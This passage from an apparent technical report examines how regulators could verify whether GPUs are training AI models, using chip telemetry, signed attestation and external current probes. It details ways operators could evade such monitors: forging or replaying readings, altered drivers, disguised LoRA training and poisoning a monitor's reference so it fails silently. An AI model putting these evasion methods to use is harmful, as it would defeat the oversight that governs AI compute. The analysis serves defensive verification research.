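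An invented example shows why such small shifts matter. Suppose a program normally causes 1,000,000 cache misses, with a standard deviation of 30,000 between runs, and an attack adds 20,000. A single infected run would be well within the normal range. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of 30,000/√n, so it would take 21 infected runs for the attack to stand out by three standard deviations, while an attacker may need only one.

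Kosasih found that the problems persisted in related research on detecting programs that steal secrets by observing a shared cache. He examined 48 papers and found recurring flaws in how researchers measured accuracy, overhead and detection speed, and in what they assumed about the attacker. Many researchers had tested only simple demonstration attacks. His own detector identified such attacks perfectly but failed against disguised versions.

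### Are hardware counters hard to sabotage?

Counters were appealing partly because they seemed more secure than antivirus software, which malware can attack directly. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Foreman, 2018) lists "protection from being sabotaged themselves by attackers" among their advantages. Foreman argues that the counters are physically part of the processor and that ordinary programs cannot write to them.

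It is reasonable to assume that nobody has tampered with the counters if the attacker controls only an ordinary program. Even then, the attacker can influence the counts by running extra code that causes real events. Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced such an attack. Although the counters worked correctly throughout, the attack lowered the precision of two malware detectors from 72–76 percent to 51–54 percent, which is close to guessing.

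The claim fails against someone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor. Foreman himself notes that in a cloud, the hypervisor decides whether a virtual machine can use the counters and which values it receives. He also mentions a proposal to add noise to the counters so that attackers cannot use them to steal encryption keys. System software that can make the values less accurate for security could also do so maliciously. Kosasih cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that an attacker can manipulate counters to bypass defenses around SGX, an Intel feature that protects a program from the rest of the computer.

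In GPU monitoring, Foreman's claim therefore holds for a provider whose tenants cannot control the driver, but not for a regulator inspecting an operator.

### Switching detectors at random

Islam and colleagues responded to evasion by building RHMD, a system that switches at random between several detectors so that an attacker can't study just one. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues describe this as making evasion harder but not impossible. An attacker who knows every detector can in theory still evade them all, but the effort required grows in proportion to the number of detectors.

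Kuruvila and colleagues also varied which counters each classifier used. They calculated that with 20 available counters, an attacker's chance of guessing the exact arrangement could be as low as 10^−1864. That number isn't very informative, because an attacker doesn't have to guess the arrangement. Malware disguised to resemble normal software on most counters could fool most of the classifiers at once.

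Their experiments are better evidence. Before the attack, the detectors were only about 76 percent accurate in a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs. Random switching restored 99.4 percent of that accuracy, so it countered one form of evasion but did not fix the detectors' original weakness.

Gargiulo's idea of keeping measurement times and samples secret under a treaty is similar to RHMD's random switching, and RHMD suggests that it could make evasion harder. The benefit may be smaller for GPUs, because nine slow, closely related signals offer less variety than hundreds of event types. Random switching also wouldn't help against replay.

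More recent accuracy figures are not much better than Kuruvila and colleagues' 76 percent. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues trained 18 types of classifier on 7,400 samples, half of them from malware. Their neural network was 82 percent accurate with 16 counters and 77 percent accurate with two, a more realistic number to read at once. They left deliberate evasion for future work. They wrote the paper for a 2024 conference, though it appeared online in 2026, so it does not show any progress since 2024.

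### Which lessons apply to GPUs

Zhou and colleagues' objection to the basic idea is weaker for training than for malware. The operations that training requires directly affect power draw and memory use, whereas malware can do the same operations as harmless software. The objection applies again if a regulator wants telemetry to show what a model is for, because that is a question about purpose, as is whether software is malicious.

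GPU monitoring also benefits from longer observation. A detector may have milliseconds to notice an attack on a browser, but a verifier can watch a large training run for weeks. Averaging over that long removes most of the random variation in clock speed or power, but not the error from a badly calibrated sensor or a driver change, which shifts every reading in the same direction.

Contamination affects GPU monitoring differently from malware detection. A malware detector needs separate counts for each program, so it depends on software to divide them correctly. The nine GPU signals describe the whole chip and need no such division. When a customer rents entire GPUs for one large job, no other customer's work on those chips can distort the readings. But if one customer runs inference and training on the same chip, the signals can't be separated by workload, which is why Kimpson's hardest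 cases were those where the two shared a GPU. Nearby machines can also warm a chip that is running only one job.

Counters seem to work best when the code they monitor doesn't change. Foreman describes ConFirm, a system that checks firmware by comparing its counts with values recorded in advance. The same code runs every time, so the counts should barely change. Detectors that have to accept any normal program do worse, and Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues mention one that raised an alarm over harmless software only because the software needed a lot of computation. A GPU monitor would probably also be more reliable when it checks a declared, unchanging workload.

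Rahman and Tajdari also tested their classifier on programs that were not in its training data, avoiding the mistake that Zhou and colleagues criticized. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so their result is better supported than much of the early malware work. A verifier could extend the same test to the errors that Yang and colleagues measured by holding out individual chips, driver versions and temperature ranges.

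## Hardware guarantees that would make readings trustworthy

Testing a classifier on more chips and driver versions can prepare it for accidental measurement errors, but it can't stop an operator from replacing the readings. Preventing replacement takes a hardware-enabled mechanism, a security function built into a chip or its firmware to support outside oversight. NVIDIA's current chips already have many of the necessary parts. They hold secret keys, reject altered firmware and can prove their identity to a remote party. But according to NVIDIA's public documents, the signed proof describes the chip and its firmware, and there is no sign that it includes the power or utilization readings a monitor would use.

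### The three requirements

Rahman and Tajdari want a tamper-resistant read path, so that the monitor gets each value from a source the operator can't change. They suggest an isolated program at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or a chain of firmware in which each part checks the next before starting it. Without such a path, anyone with administrator-level control of the machine can return invented numbers.

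Another proposed guarantee is an authenticated channel from the GPU to the verifier. A key rooted in the hardware signs the readings, and a nonce and a rate limit on messages protect against replay. The channel ensures that each value is current, comes from the stated chip and has not been altered in transit. Without it, the operator could replace a correct reading of 650 watts with one recorded during the previous day's inference before sending the report to the verifier.

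The last requirement is secure boot of the monitoring software, which means that the computer checks the software's signature before running it. This would protect the polling process, the code that calculates features and the classifier's weights from alteration. Without it, the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference, and genuine readings would lead to a false verdict.

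For a reading to be trustworthy, the chip has to take the measurement and sign it before any software under the operator's control handles the value. A signature shows which key signed a number but not where the number came from. If the driver fetched a power reading and handed it back to the chip to sign, an altered driver could substitute a false reading of 300 watts, and the chip would sign it. If the chip measures and signs first, and the verifier runs the classifier on its own computers, the software on the operator's machine only passes messages along. It could lose a message but not forge one, so secure boot of that software would matter much less.

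### One signed reading, step by step

Digital signatures use a pair of matching keys. The chip keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and changing a single digit of the message makes the check fail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for measurements of computing activity. The chip creates its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and shares the public key before the measurements begin.

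Suppose that a verifier sends chip A the nonce 7F3A at noon. (A real nonce would be much longer.) At 12:00:41 the chip is training a model and draws 650 watts. Its firmware puts together a message

m = (chip A, nonce 7F3A, sequence number 41, time 12:00:41, power 650 W, eight other readings)

and computes the signature

s = Sign(private key of chip A, m).

The driver, the polling agent and the network then carry m and s to the verifier, who checks the signature with chip A's public key and compares the nonce, sequence number and time with the values it expects. It also checks a certificate from the chip's vendor which says that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. These checks would catch the following attempts:

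| What the operator tries | How the verifier notices |
|---|---|
| Changes 650 watts to 300 | The signature does not fit the altered message. |
| Sends yesterday's inference | The message contains yesterday's nonce. |
| Sends a reading from 20 seconds ago again | That sequence number has already arrived. |
| Sends readings from chip B, which is running inference | The signature fits chip B's key, not chip A's. |
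| Signs invented readings with a new key | The vendor has issued no certificate for the key. |
| Drops readings 42 to 60 | Reading 61 arrives straight after reading 41. |

The nonce also lets the verifier rely less on the chip's clock, because the chip can't sign a message containing the nonce before the nonce arrives. If the verifier sends a nonce at 12:00 and gets the signed reading at 12:01, the chip signed it during that minute. By sending a new nonce every minute, the verifier could date every signature to within about a minute even if the chip's clock were wrong.

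Missing readings are harder to deal with. The sequence numbers reveal a gap but not what the chip did during it, and honest sites lose messages too. Including a running total of the chip's energy use in each signed message would help. If the readings stop for ten minutes and the total rises by 390,000 joules over that time, the chip averaged 390,000 / 600 = 650 watts, so it was under heavy load during the gap. NVIDIA's existing energy counter restarts when someone reloads the driver, so a protected version would have to keep its value across reloads.

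Signing wouldn't add much data. Nine four-byte readings taken every second add up to 1,080 bytes in 30 seconds. The chip could sign those 30 seconds of readings as one batch, and the identity, nonce, sequence number, time and a typical 64-byte signature would add about 130 bytes, or 12 percent. A verifier monitoring 100,000 chips would have to check about 3,300 signatures a second, which an ordinary server can do.

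### What NVIDIA's attestation covers

Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs, which a remote party can check. NVIDIA has published few details of how its version works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip and comparing them with patents and other public documents.

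Each chip has a unique secret key fused into it during manufacture. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that nobody can change this firmware between loading and the next reset. The chip then derives a second key from the first key and from measurements of the firmware. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file or setting, and it changes if the file or setting does.

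The verifier requests a report, which the chip signs with the second key. The report has 64 records, each holding the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that connects the key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the last certificate, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate is no longer valid, and compares the hashes with a list of permitted values that NVIDIA provides.

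NVIDIA's attestation result is good evidence that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but it doesn't appear to include any telemetry. *GPU Claims* lists what NVIDIA's attestation software reports about each GPU, and the newest version has 31 entries. They cover the certificates, the hardware model, the firmware and driver versions, whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot is on and whether someone has enabled debugging functions. None is a reading of power, temperature, memory or utilization. A sample record for NVIDIA's attestation tool is similar, containing a nonce, version numbers, a block of encoded evidence and a certificate.

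NVIDIA never explicitly says that the signature leaves out telemetry, and its documents may be out of date, since *GPU Claims* still describes a check that the chip belongs to the older Ampere or Hopper generation. But the verifier compares the hash of each of the 64 records with a fixed list of permitted values, and the hash of a power reading that changed every second would almost never match. The records, including the undocumented ones, are therefore very unlikely to contain live telemetry.

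The report also doesn't show that the kernel driver is genuine, even though it gives a driver version. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel module on a Hopper system. A reply explains that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. A GPU could therefore pass attestation while an altered driver gave NVML false readings.

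### Confidential Computing could protect the driver

NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode could close this gap. It works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the mode extends this protection to the GPU and encrypts the link between the CPU and GPU. The CPU also signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loads at launch, and a remote party can check this measurement alongside the GPU's own report.

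A verifier could use this to approve one exact package of operating system, driver, NVML and polling agent. The CPU's signed measurement would show that the approved package had started, and the agent could sign its readings with a key created inside the virtual machine. In theory, this would meet much of what Rahman and Tajdari ask for, using hardware already on sale.

The customer normally administers the confidential virtual machine, which Gu and colleagues note has full privileges to configure the GPU. If this arrangement were used for monitoring, the suspected party would control the driver. The verifier would have to require a package that lets the customer run programs but not change system software. The CPU also measures the software only at launch, so its report would not show that someone had taken over an agent afterwards.

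Confidential Computing may even remove the readings. According to NVIDIA, the full mode on the H100 disables all performance counters so that an attacker can't use them to work out what the chip is processing. It is unclear whether this affects the slow power and utilization readings in NVML. Either way, secrecy conflicts with monitoring, because a spy may be able to learn about a workload from the same readings a verifier uses.

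To monitor a large training job, a verifier also needs to know which GPUs work together. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines Blackwell servers in which several customers share the connections among GPUs. A customer can verify the CPU's evidence, the GPU's confidential mode and the apparent health of the connections. Attestation does not yet cover the program that manages those connections or the routing tables that determine which GPU can reach which, so a verifier would have to trust the operator for both.

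### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA also sells no-cost access, in effect, to something that looks very close to a governance monitor.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service combines telemetry with attestation and is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of the company's data-center GPUs. A software agent on the host computer collects readings and streams them to NVIDIA's cloud, where customers can view them and receive alerts. The agent's GPU readings include power, temperature, clocks, utilization and memory (NVIDIA, 2026), which cover most of the nine signals in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

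The agent also requests a signed attestation report from each GPU. NVIDIA runs these integrity checks daily or on demand, and a remote service returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The restriction seems specific to Fleet Intelligence, since Hopper chips can produce attestation reports in other settings.

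NVIDIA describes the telemetry stream and the integrity check as separate functions, and mentions the signature only in connection with the check. An operator could therefore pass today's check with genuine firmware while an altered driver fed false readings to the agent. The agent's source code is public so that customers can see what it collects, but an operator could also use it to build a modified version. These are not flaws in the product, because its customers monitor their own machines and would gain nothing by falsifying the readings.

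NVIDIA could in principle add power readings to its chips' signed reports through a firmware update, and the change may be fairly small. The chips already have a protected key and can sign a report that contains a verifier's nonce, and their firmware already supplies the readings. But the part of the chip that signs reports may not have access to the sensors, and NVIDIA hasn't published enough about the design for outsiders to tell. The chip would also have to sign far more often than once a day.

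### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature protects a reading whether or not it is accurate, so it does not remove calibration errors. Disguised training also passes every check, because its readings are genuine.

Signing also doesn't reveal chips that the verifier doesn't know about. An operator could send accurate readings from 10,000 registered chips and train on another 10,000 that lack the necessary hardware. O'Gara and colleagues warn about this kind of selective reporting and propose that chips verify which other chips they connect to. One version would seal a fixed set of chips into a pod with little bandwidth to the outside. Another would have each chip check the identity of its neighbors and limit how many it can exchange data with.

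Training that splits the data among groups of chips could get around these limits, because the groups mainly need to exchange averaged gradients. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry those averages between pods that are supposed to be separate. Falsifying telemetry would take more work, since every chip in the training run reports on itself.

**Trust in the vendor.** Attestation requires a verifier to trust NVIDIA even more than before, because the company also publishes the list of permitted hashes and runs the service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. Anyone who controlled these functions and the signing keys could approve firmware that signs false readings. Gu and colleagues found the system hard to inspect because most of it is closed and very complex. Rival states would probably want to inspect the design and have some say in which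 firmware counts as approved.

**Flaws in trusted hardware.** Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this type. Gu and colleagues cite about a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, which NVIDIA's mode depends on. They also reported their own findings to NVIDIA. CPU vendors can fix many such flaws by updating firmware or microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. A verifier can use attestation to reject chips with outdated GPU firmware, but it can't protect itself against a flaw that only the operator knows about.

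The vendors leave some physical attacks out of scope, including opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues say is difficult and could easily destroy the chip. The scope also excludes availability, so whoever controls the host can shut the system down at will. Customers can therefore lose service, and no existing guarantee requires an operator to keep supplying readings to a verifier.

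An operator has years to physically attack the chips it owns. If it copied a chip's private key, it could use another device to sign any reading. O'Gara and colleagues add that the equipment for such attacks is getting cheaper and more widely available.

The number of chips in a frontier run makes physically extracting their keys harder. If a laboratory needed one day per chip, extracting the keys from a 60,000-chip run would take it 164 years, or take 100 laboratories about 20 months. Imperfect physical protection can therefore still be useful against very large runs, provided that breaking one chip doesn't help with the next. A software flaw that worked on every chip would not be limited by the number of chips.

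The protection needed also depends on how much the operator fears discovery. Tamper-evident packaging lets an inspector notice an attack quickly but doesn't stop it. This could be enough for an operator who wants to appear compliant, as long as inspectors can visit. For an operator who no longer cares about getting caught, O'Gara and colleagues consider enclosures that erase keys or disable the chip when someone breaks in.

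### Broader proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms

O'Gara and colleagues' proposals came out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Among them, the one most similar to signed readings is compute accounting, in which a chip signs a measure of how much work it has done, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or energy. This avoids having to tell training from inference, but the choice of measure matters. A chip's clock runs whatever the chip is doing, so a signed count of cycles gives only an upper limit on training. A count of arithmetic operations would be more informative, though it would still include inference.

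Another proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip would need a signed digital license to work at full speed, and the license would run out after a set amount of computing. Each license would carry a number and the identity of one chip, so nobody could use it twice or on a different chip. If an operator stopped reporting readings, a regulator could refuse to issue it new licenses. Intel already sells licenses that unlock functions on some of its processors, but its customers have much less reason to attack the mechanism than an operator hiding a training run would.

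The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, in work commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a powerful AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had stayed within agreed limits, or enforce the limits itself.

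A flexHEG would change monitoring more than signed telemetry does, because a monitor inside the box could observe the computation directly instead of inferring it from nine slow readings. Many disguises that work against a telemetry classifier might then fail. The detailed evidence could also stay in the box, and only a signed verdict would leave. But everyone would have to trust the monitor's design, and a monitor with access to every instruction also has access to the customer's code, weights and data. A flaw in it could do far more damage than a leaked series of power readings.

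FlexHEGs are still a concept. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider hardware built into new accelerators, equipment added to existing ones, and changes to firmware and software.

### Cost and timing

O'Gara and colleagues think added security might not raise the price of a leading AI chip by a large percentage, because these chips are already expensive. They are more concerned about delay, since significant design changes could take several years to reach production and manufacturers keep selling unprotected chips in the meantime. If a redesign took three years and chips then stayed in service for three, the lifetime they assume for current AI chips, the last unprotected chips would leave service about six years after the decision to redesign. This would take longer if some operators kept old hardware running. Because of this delay,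 they see particular value in measures that can be added to existing chips.

Sealed enclosures would also make data centers harder to run. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so an enclosure has to release heat without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians couldn't open it for ordinary repairs. If each enclosure wrongly detected a break-in only once a century, a cluster of 60,000 chips would have about 148 false alarms in a 90-day training run, or more than one a day. Erasing a key in response to a false alarm might interrupt the run, and permanently disabling the chip would mean buying a new one.

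Developers who isolate their data centers from the internet for security could store signed readings and hand them over later, but the verifier would still need a way to send nonces in. Exchanging nonces and readings less often would make it less certain when each reading was taken.

### Objections from vendors and privacy advocates

In its announcement of what became Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA emphasizes that customers choose whether to install it and that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors." NVIDIA is describing a product, not opposing any particular law, but mandatory reporting would take away the customer's choice, and slowing a chip when its license expires comes close to a kill switch. These objections are weaker against signed power readings, which would need neither a kill switch nor access to a customer's data.

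The best-known precedent for hardware oversight is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to let government agencies listen to encrypted calls once they had established their legal authority. Critics objected that it threatened privacy and had weaknesses that could cause leaks, and it never came into wide use. O'Gara and colleagues expect similar suspicion of any plan to monitor AI hardware unless the plan includes strong protections against government abuse.

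The nine signals in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier exclude code and data, so collecting them is much less intrusive than collecting the code and data themselves. But the readings would show when a company trains and how heavily it uses its chips, which competitors would like to know. Military users would have even more to hide. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that fear of leaks could push developers to work faster to stay ahead, and that a central store of readings would attract attackers.

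Limiting the rules to high-end data-center AI chips would meet some of these concerns. Those chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so almost all private computing would be unaffected. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could also benefit chipmakers by reducing the need for wider export controls and letting them sell to more countries. However, they think governments would need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before relaxing existing controls.

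### Legal status in late 2026

Rules on large training runs have generally relied on what developers report. Executive Order 14110 did so before its repeal, and the European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold. According to O'Gara and colleagues, signed measurements would be valuable for complying with such rules, but neither rule required them.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where export-controlled AI chips are. Verifying a chip's location does not show whether it is training a model, running inference or idle.

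It is uncertain whether any law in force or pending in late 2026 requires authenticated usage telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari cite none in their June 2026 paper and present the hardware that would provide such telemetry as something engineers still have to build.

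## Sensors that the verifier owns

Chips that sign their own readings may be years away, and many chips already in service may never gain that ability. A verifier could instead use an external probe, a sensor that it owns and attaches outside the chip, such as on a GPU's power cable. The operator's software can't alter the sensor's readings, but the verifier has to keep people away from the sensor and know what readings permitted work produces.

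### How a current probe works

An electric current creates a magnetic field around the wire that carries it, and the field changes with the current. A Rogowski probe is a flexible coil that closes around a cable without cutting it or touching the metal inside. A changing field produces a voltage in the coil,

v = M × dI/dt,

where I is the current and M depends on the shape of the coil. The probe's electronics add up this voltage over time to recover the changes in current. A digitizer then turns the result into numbers for the verifier's computer.

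Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson both used probes that output 50 millivolts per ampere. If a GPU on a 12-volt cable suddenly draws 120 watts more, the current rises by 10 amperes and the probe's output rises by half a volt. The output then returns to zero within a few hundredths of a second, even if the power stays high, because this kind of probe doesn't respond to a steady current. The probe therefore records rapid changes in the GPU's activity but not its overall power use, which requires a power meter.

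The measurement never passes through the GPU's firmware, the driver or NVML. An operator with administrator rights can still influence it, but only by changing the work the chip does. The verifier must also protect the link between the digitizer and its own records, but it chooses that equipment and can have the equipment sign the data.

### Recognizing training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp attached a probe to one NVIDIA H200 NVL, a plug-in data-center GPU card. They recorded inference and three forms of training ten times each on 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, for 680 recordings. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, ten times each, which brought the total to 930. Each recording lasted five seconds and contains nearly 50 million measurements, taken at about 10 million a second. Polling nine NVML signals once a second over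 the same five seconds gives 45 measurements.

They reduced each recording to 30 features, most of which describe how the signal is spread across frequencies. None depends on the signal's overall strength. A two-stage random forest then separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Labeling every recording as training would have been 55 percent accurate, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

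The weight update, which inference lacks, distinguishes training most clearly. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that the speed of the chip's memory probably limits this step, so the chip briefly does less arithmetic and draws less current. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95 percent when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper equipment than they did.

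They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, ten for each model under each disguise. They then trained the forest on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, holding out each disguise in turn. The forest detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. For the remaining one, which uses the low-compute fine-tuning method LoRA, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate was 48 to 88 percent, reflecting differences among the 17 models. Rahman and Tajdari also got their worst result against a disguise based on LoRA.

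The forest struggled because the weight update took up only about 1 percent of each recording, so it barely changed features calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a test that looks for a single deep dip in the current. It measures

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median of the whole recording).

If the signal has a median strength of 10 and falls to 3.2 during the update, the depth of the dip is 0.68, which was typical of this disguise. The test relabels a recording as training if the dip is deep enough and consists mostly of low frequencies, which rules out most pauses when the chip is idle. This test raised detection to between 98 and 100 percent.

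The improvement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the other held-out results. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the test to catch this particular disguise, so the disguise was no longer new to the system as a whole. They also set the required depth so that the test would add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the depth using some recordings and checked it on others, the test did add false alarms.

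Disguise also slowed the training. Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown for four of the models, which processed 28 to 69 percent fewer tokens per second than under ordinary full fine-tuning. At the same losses, a 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days. This comparison understates the penalty for the LoRA disguise, because LoRA is normally much faster than full fine-tuning.

The study used a single GPU, so nobody knows how well the forest would work on another chip. In all of its inference examples, the models processed blocks of text in a single pass rather than writing an answer token by token, as a chatbot does. That makes the false alarms on Kimpson's prompt processing more worrying, because prompt processing is the kind of inference the forest had learned from. However, Kimpson's model was far smaller than the models in the study.

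### Checking for declared work instead

A classifier needs examples of training, and the verifier has to guess which disguises an operator will use. Kimpson avoided this by modeling only the work the operator declares. The verifier records the operator's chip running the declared work, and the monitor later flags anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this approach in a report on verifying AI agreements, but Kimpson found no earlier test of it with sensors outside the chip.

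A monitor that checks a chip's activity against the work the operator declared should be harder to evade than a classifier, because hidden training has to look like that specific work rather than just unlike training. An alarm shows that the chip did undeclared work, which may or may not be training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work, which is correct if the agreement requires the operator to declare everything.

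Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 NVL. The declared work was text generation, prompt processing and idle time, all with a small language model of 168 million parameters. His monitor scores each five-second window of the recordings with an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the windows at a random value. A window with unusual values is separated from the rest after only a few splits, so it gets a high score, and the monitor flags it if the score is above a threshold.

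The isolation forest learns what normal work looks like from 680 windows, or about 57 minutes, of the recordings of declared work, called the reference. Kimpson used another 340 windows of the reference, about 28 minutes, to set the threshold so that 5 percent of these windows would score above it.

On a separate test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared text generation. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, counting only episodes that set off a new alarm. For 47 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. He counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

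In every episode, the chip alternated between training and inference. Kimpson also recorded training that ran alongside inference as a second program, and the monitor flagged every window of it. Those recordings came from the data he used to develop the monitor, so they are a less independent test. The lowest score in these runs was 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629. None of his disguises adapted to the monitor, and he did not try the LoRA disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect.

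The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle time. It raised none during the 28 minutes of text generation, though that test was too short to rule out a rate as high as about six an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, inspectors at a site with 60,000 chips would get about 6,800 alarms an hour, so they would have to combine the evidence from many chips before investigating.

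Normal work also changes from day to day. A reference that Kimpson built from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29 percent of the text generation he recorded on other days. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 windows of text generation, each the first window of its run. A verifier should therefore record the reference over several visits. It would also need to record far more kinds of work than Kimpson did, because an AI company may serve many models under changing demand.

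### Loud and silent failure

The monitor depends completely on its reference. Leaving out idle time can cause either a loud failure, with constant alarms, or a silent one, depending on which part of the reference the omission affects:

| Work used to learn what is normal | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Windows flagged when training ran beside inference | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
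| Text generation, prompt processing, idle | Text generation, idle | 0.629 | 100% | One alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | 0.569 | 100% | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | 0.786 | 0% | No alarms |

The silent failure in the third row comes from how Kimpson set the threshold. Only 5 percent of the recordings used to set it may score above it. Half of those recordings are of idle time, which is unfamiliar and gets high scores, so the threshold rises to the top of the idle scores, above the scores for training.

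An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the verifier records the reference. In Kimpson's test, 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training, were enough to hide the hardest run because they made up 5.03 percent (18/358) of the recordings that set the threshold, slightly more than the 5 percent allowed above it.

A stricter threshold makes it easier to hide a run. When Kimpson allowed only 1 percent of the reference to score above the threshold, four windows were enough to hide the same run. A verifier that wants fewer false alarms therefore needs a cleaner reference.

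Training can also contaminate the recordings that define normal work. When training made up 7 percent of these recordings, the monitor classified all of a separate full fine-tuning run as normal, though it still flagged all LoRA training.

A monitor that never raises an alarm produces the same output as a working monitor at an honest site, so the verifier needs positive controls, which are known training runs that should set off an alarm. These runs must resemble the training an operator might hide. A control that ran ordinary training would not have revealed the 18 contaminated windows, but one that ran training alongside declared inference would have.

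Such controls are more useful with an external probe than with telemetry, because the operator can't switch the probe's output between genuine and replayed readings. Knowing about the control doesn't help the operator unless it can also tamper with the equipment.

Inspectors would have to witness the reference recordings to make sure nobody trains a model during them. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads. Inspectors can compare a warhead's measurements with those of a known warhead, called a template, but first they have to establish that the template is a real warhead.

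### Comparing reported power with power at the wall

An external meter can also check the readings that a chip reports about itself. The smart-plug comparison by Rahman and Tajdari, on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 consumer GPU, gives a formula for this. For ordinary workloads, they found

wall power = 0.97 × NVML power + 76.1 watts,

with a typical error of 38 watts. The 76.1 watts are roughly what the rest of the computer uses while the GPU works.

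Suppose the driver reports 150 watts when the GPU is drawing 350. For the reported figure, the formula predicts 0.97 × 150 + 76.1, or about 222 watts at the wall, but the plug should read about 416. The gap of 194 watts is about five times the typical error, so a verifier would have good reason to doubt the report.

The difficulty is that the plug also measures the computer's main processor, which NVML doesn't cover. Some of the disguised programs in the study kept this processor busy, and the rest of the computer then used 180 to 230 watts on average:

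| Situation | Reported GPU power | True GPU power | Rest of the computer | Wall power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, ordinary processor load | 150 W | 150 W | 72 W | 222 W |
| Honest report, busy processor | 150 W | 150 W | 180–230 W | 330–380 W |
| Forged report, ordinary processor load | 150 W | 350 W | 66 W | 416 W |

An operator with a forged report could blame the additional power on the processor. To explain 416 watts, the rest of the computer would have to use 266 watts, which is only 36 watts, or less than one typical error, above the top of the range that Rahman and Tajdari measured. When they fitted the formula to all 49 workloads, including the disguised ones, it became 1.50 × NVML power + 42.7 watts and the typical error grew to 62 watts, which puts the forged report only about 2.4 typical errors from the prediction.

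Rahman and Tajdari see the processor's power draw as an advantage, since a meter at the wall can reveal the extra work that some disguises require. But many legitimate jobs also keep the processor busy, so a verifier would probably need to meter the processor separately or measure the power supplied to the GPU.

These numbers come from one desktop computer and do not apply to a server, which has different fans, processors and power supplies, but they give a rough idea of how the check might scale. If a server had eight GPUs and each added an independent error of 38 watts, the total error would be 38 × √8, or about 107 watts. One forged reading would shift the total by 194 watts, less than twice that error, while eight would shift it by 1,552 watts, more than 14 times the error. The comparison would therefore detect false readings more reliably in a large training run, where every chip has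 to misreport, than on a single GPU. Errors shared by all the machines, such as a rise in fan speed on a hot day, would make it less reliable.

An operator could avoid a mismatch with the verifier's meter by replaying readings from permitted work that uses the same average power. The verifier could then compare the two series second by second, because an old recording is unlikely to rise and fall at the same moments as the meter's readings. A more careful operator would report the true power and forge only the other eight signals. The reported power would then match the meter, but the classifier would still receive eight false signals. Nobody has tested how well the classifier works on power alone.

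### Measuring a whole data center

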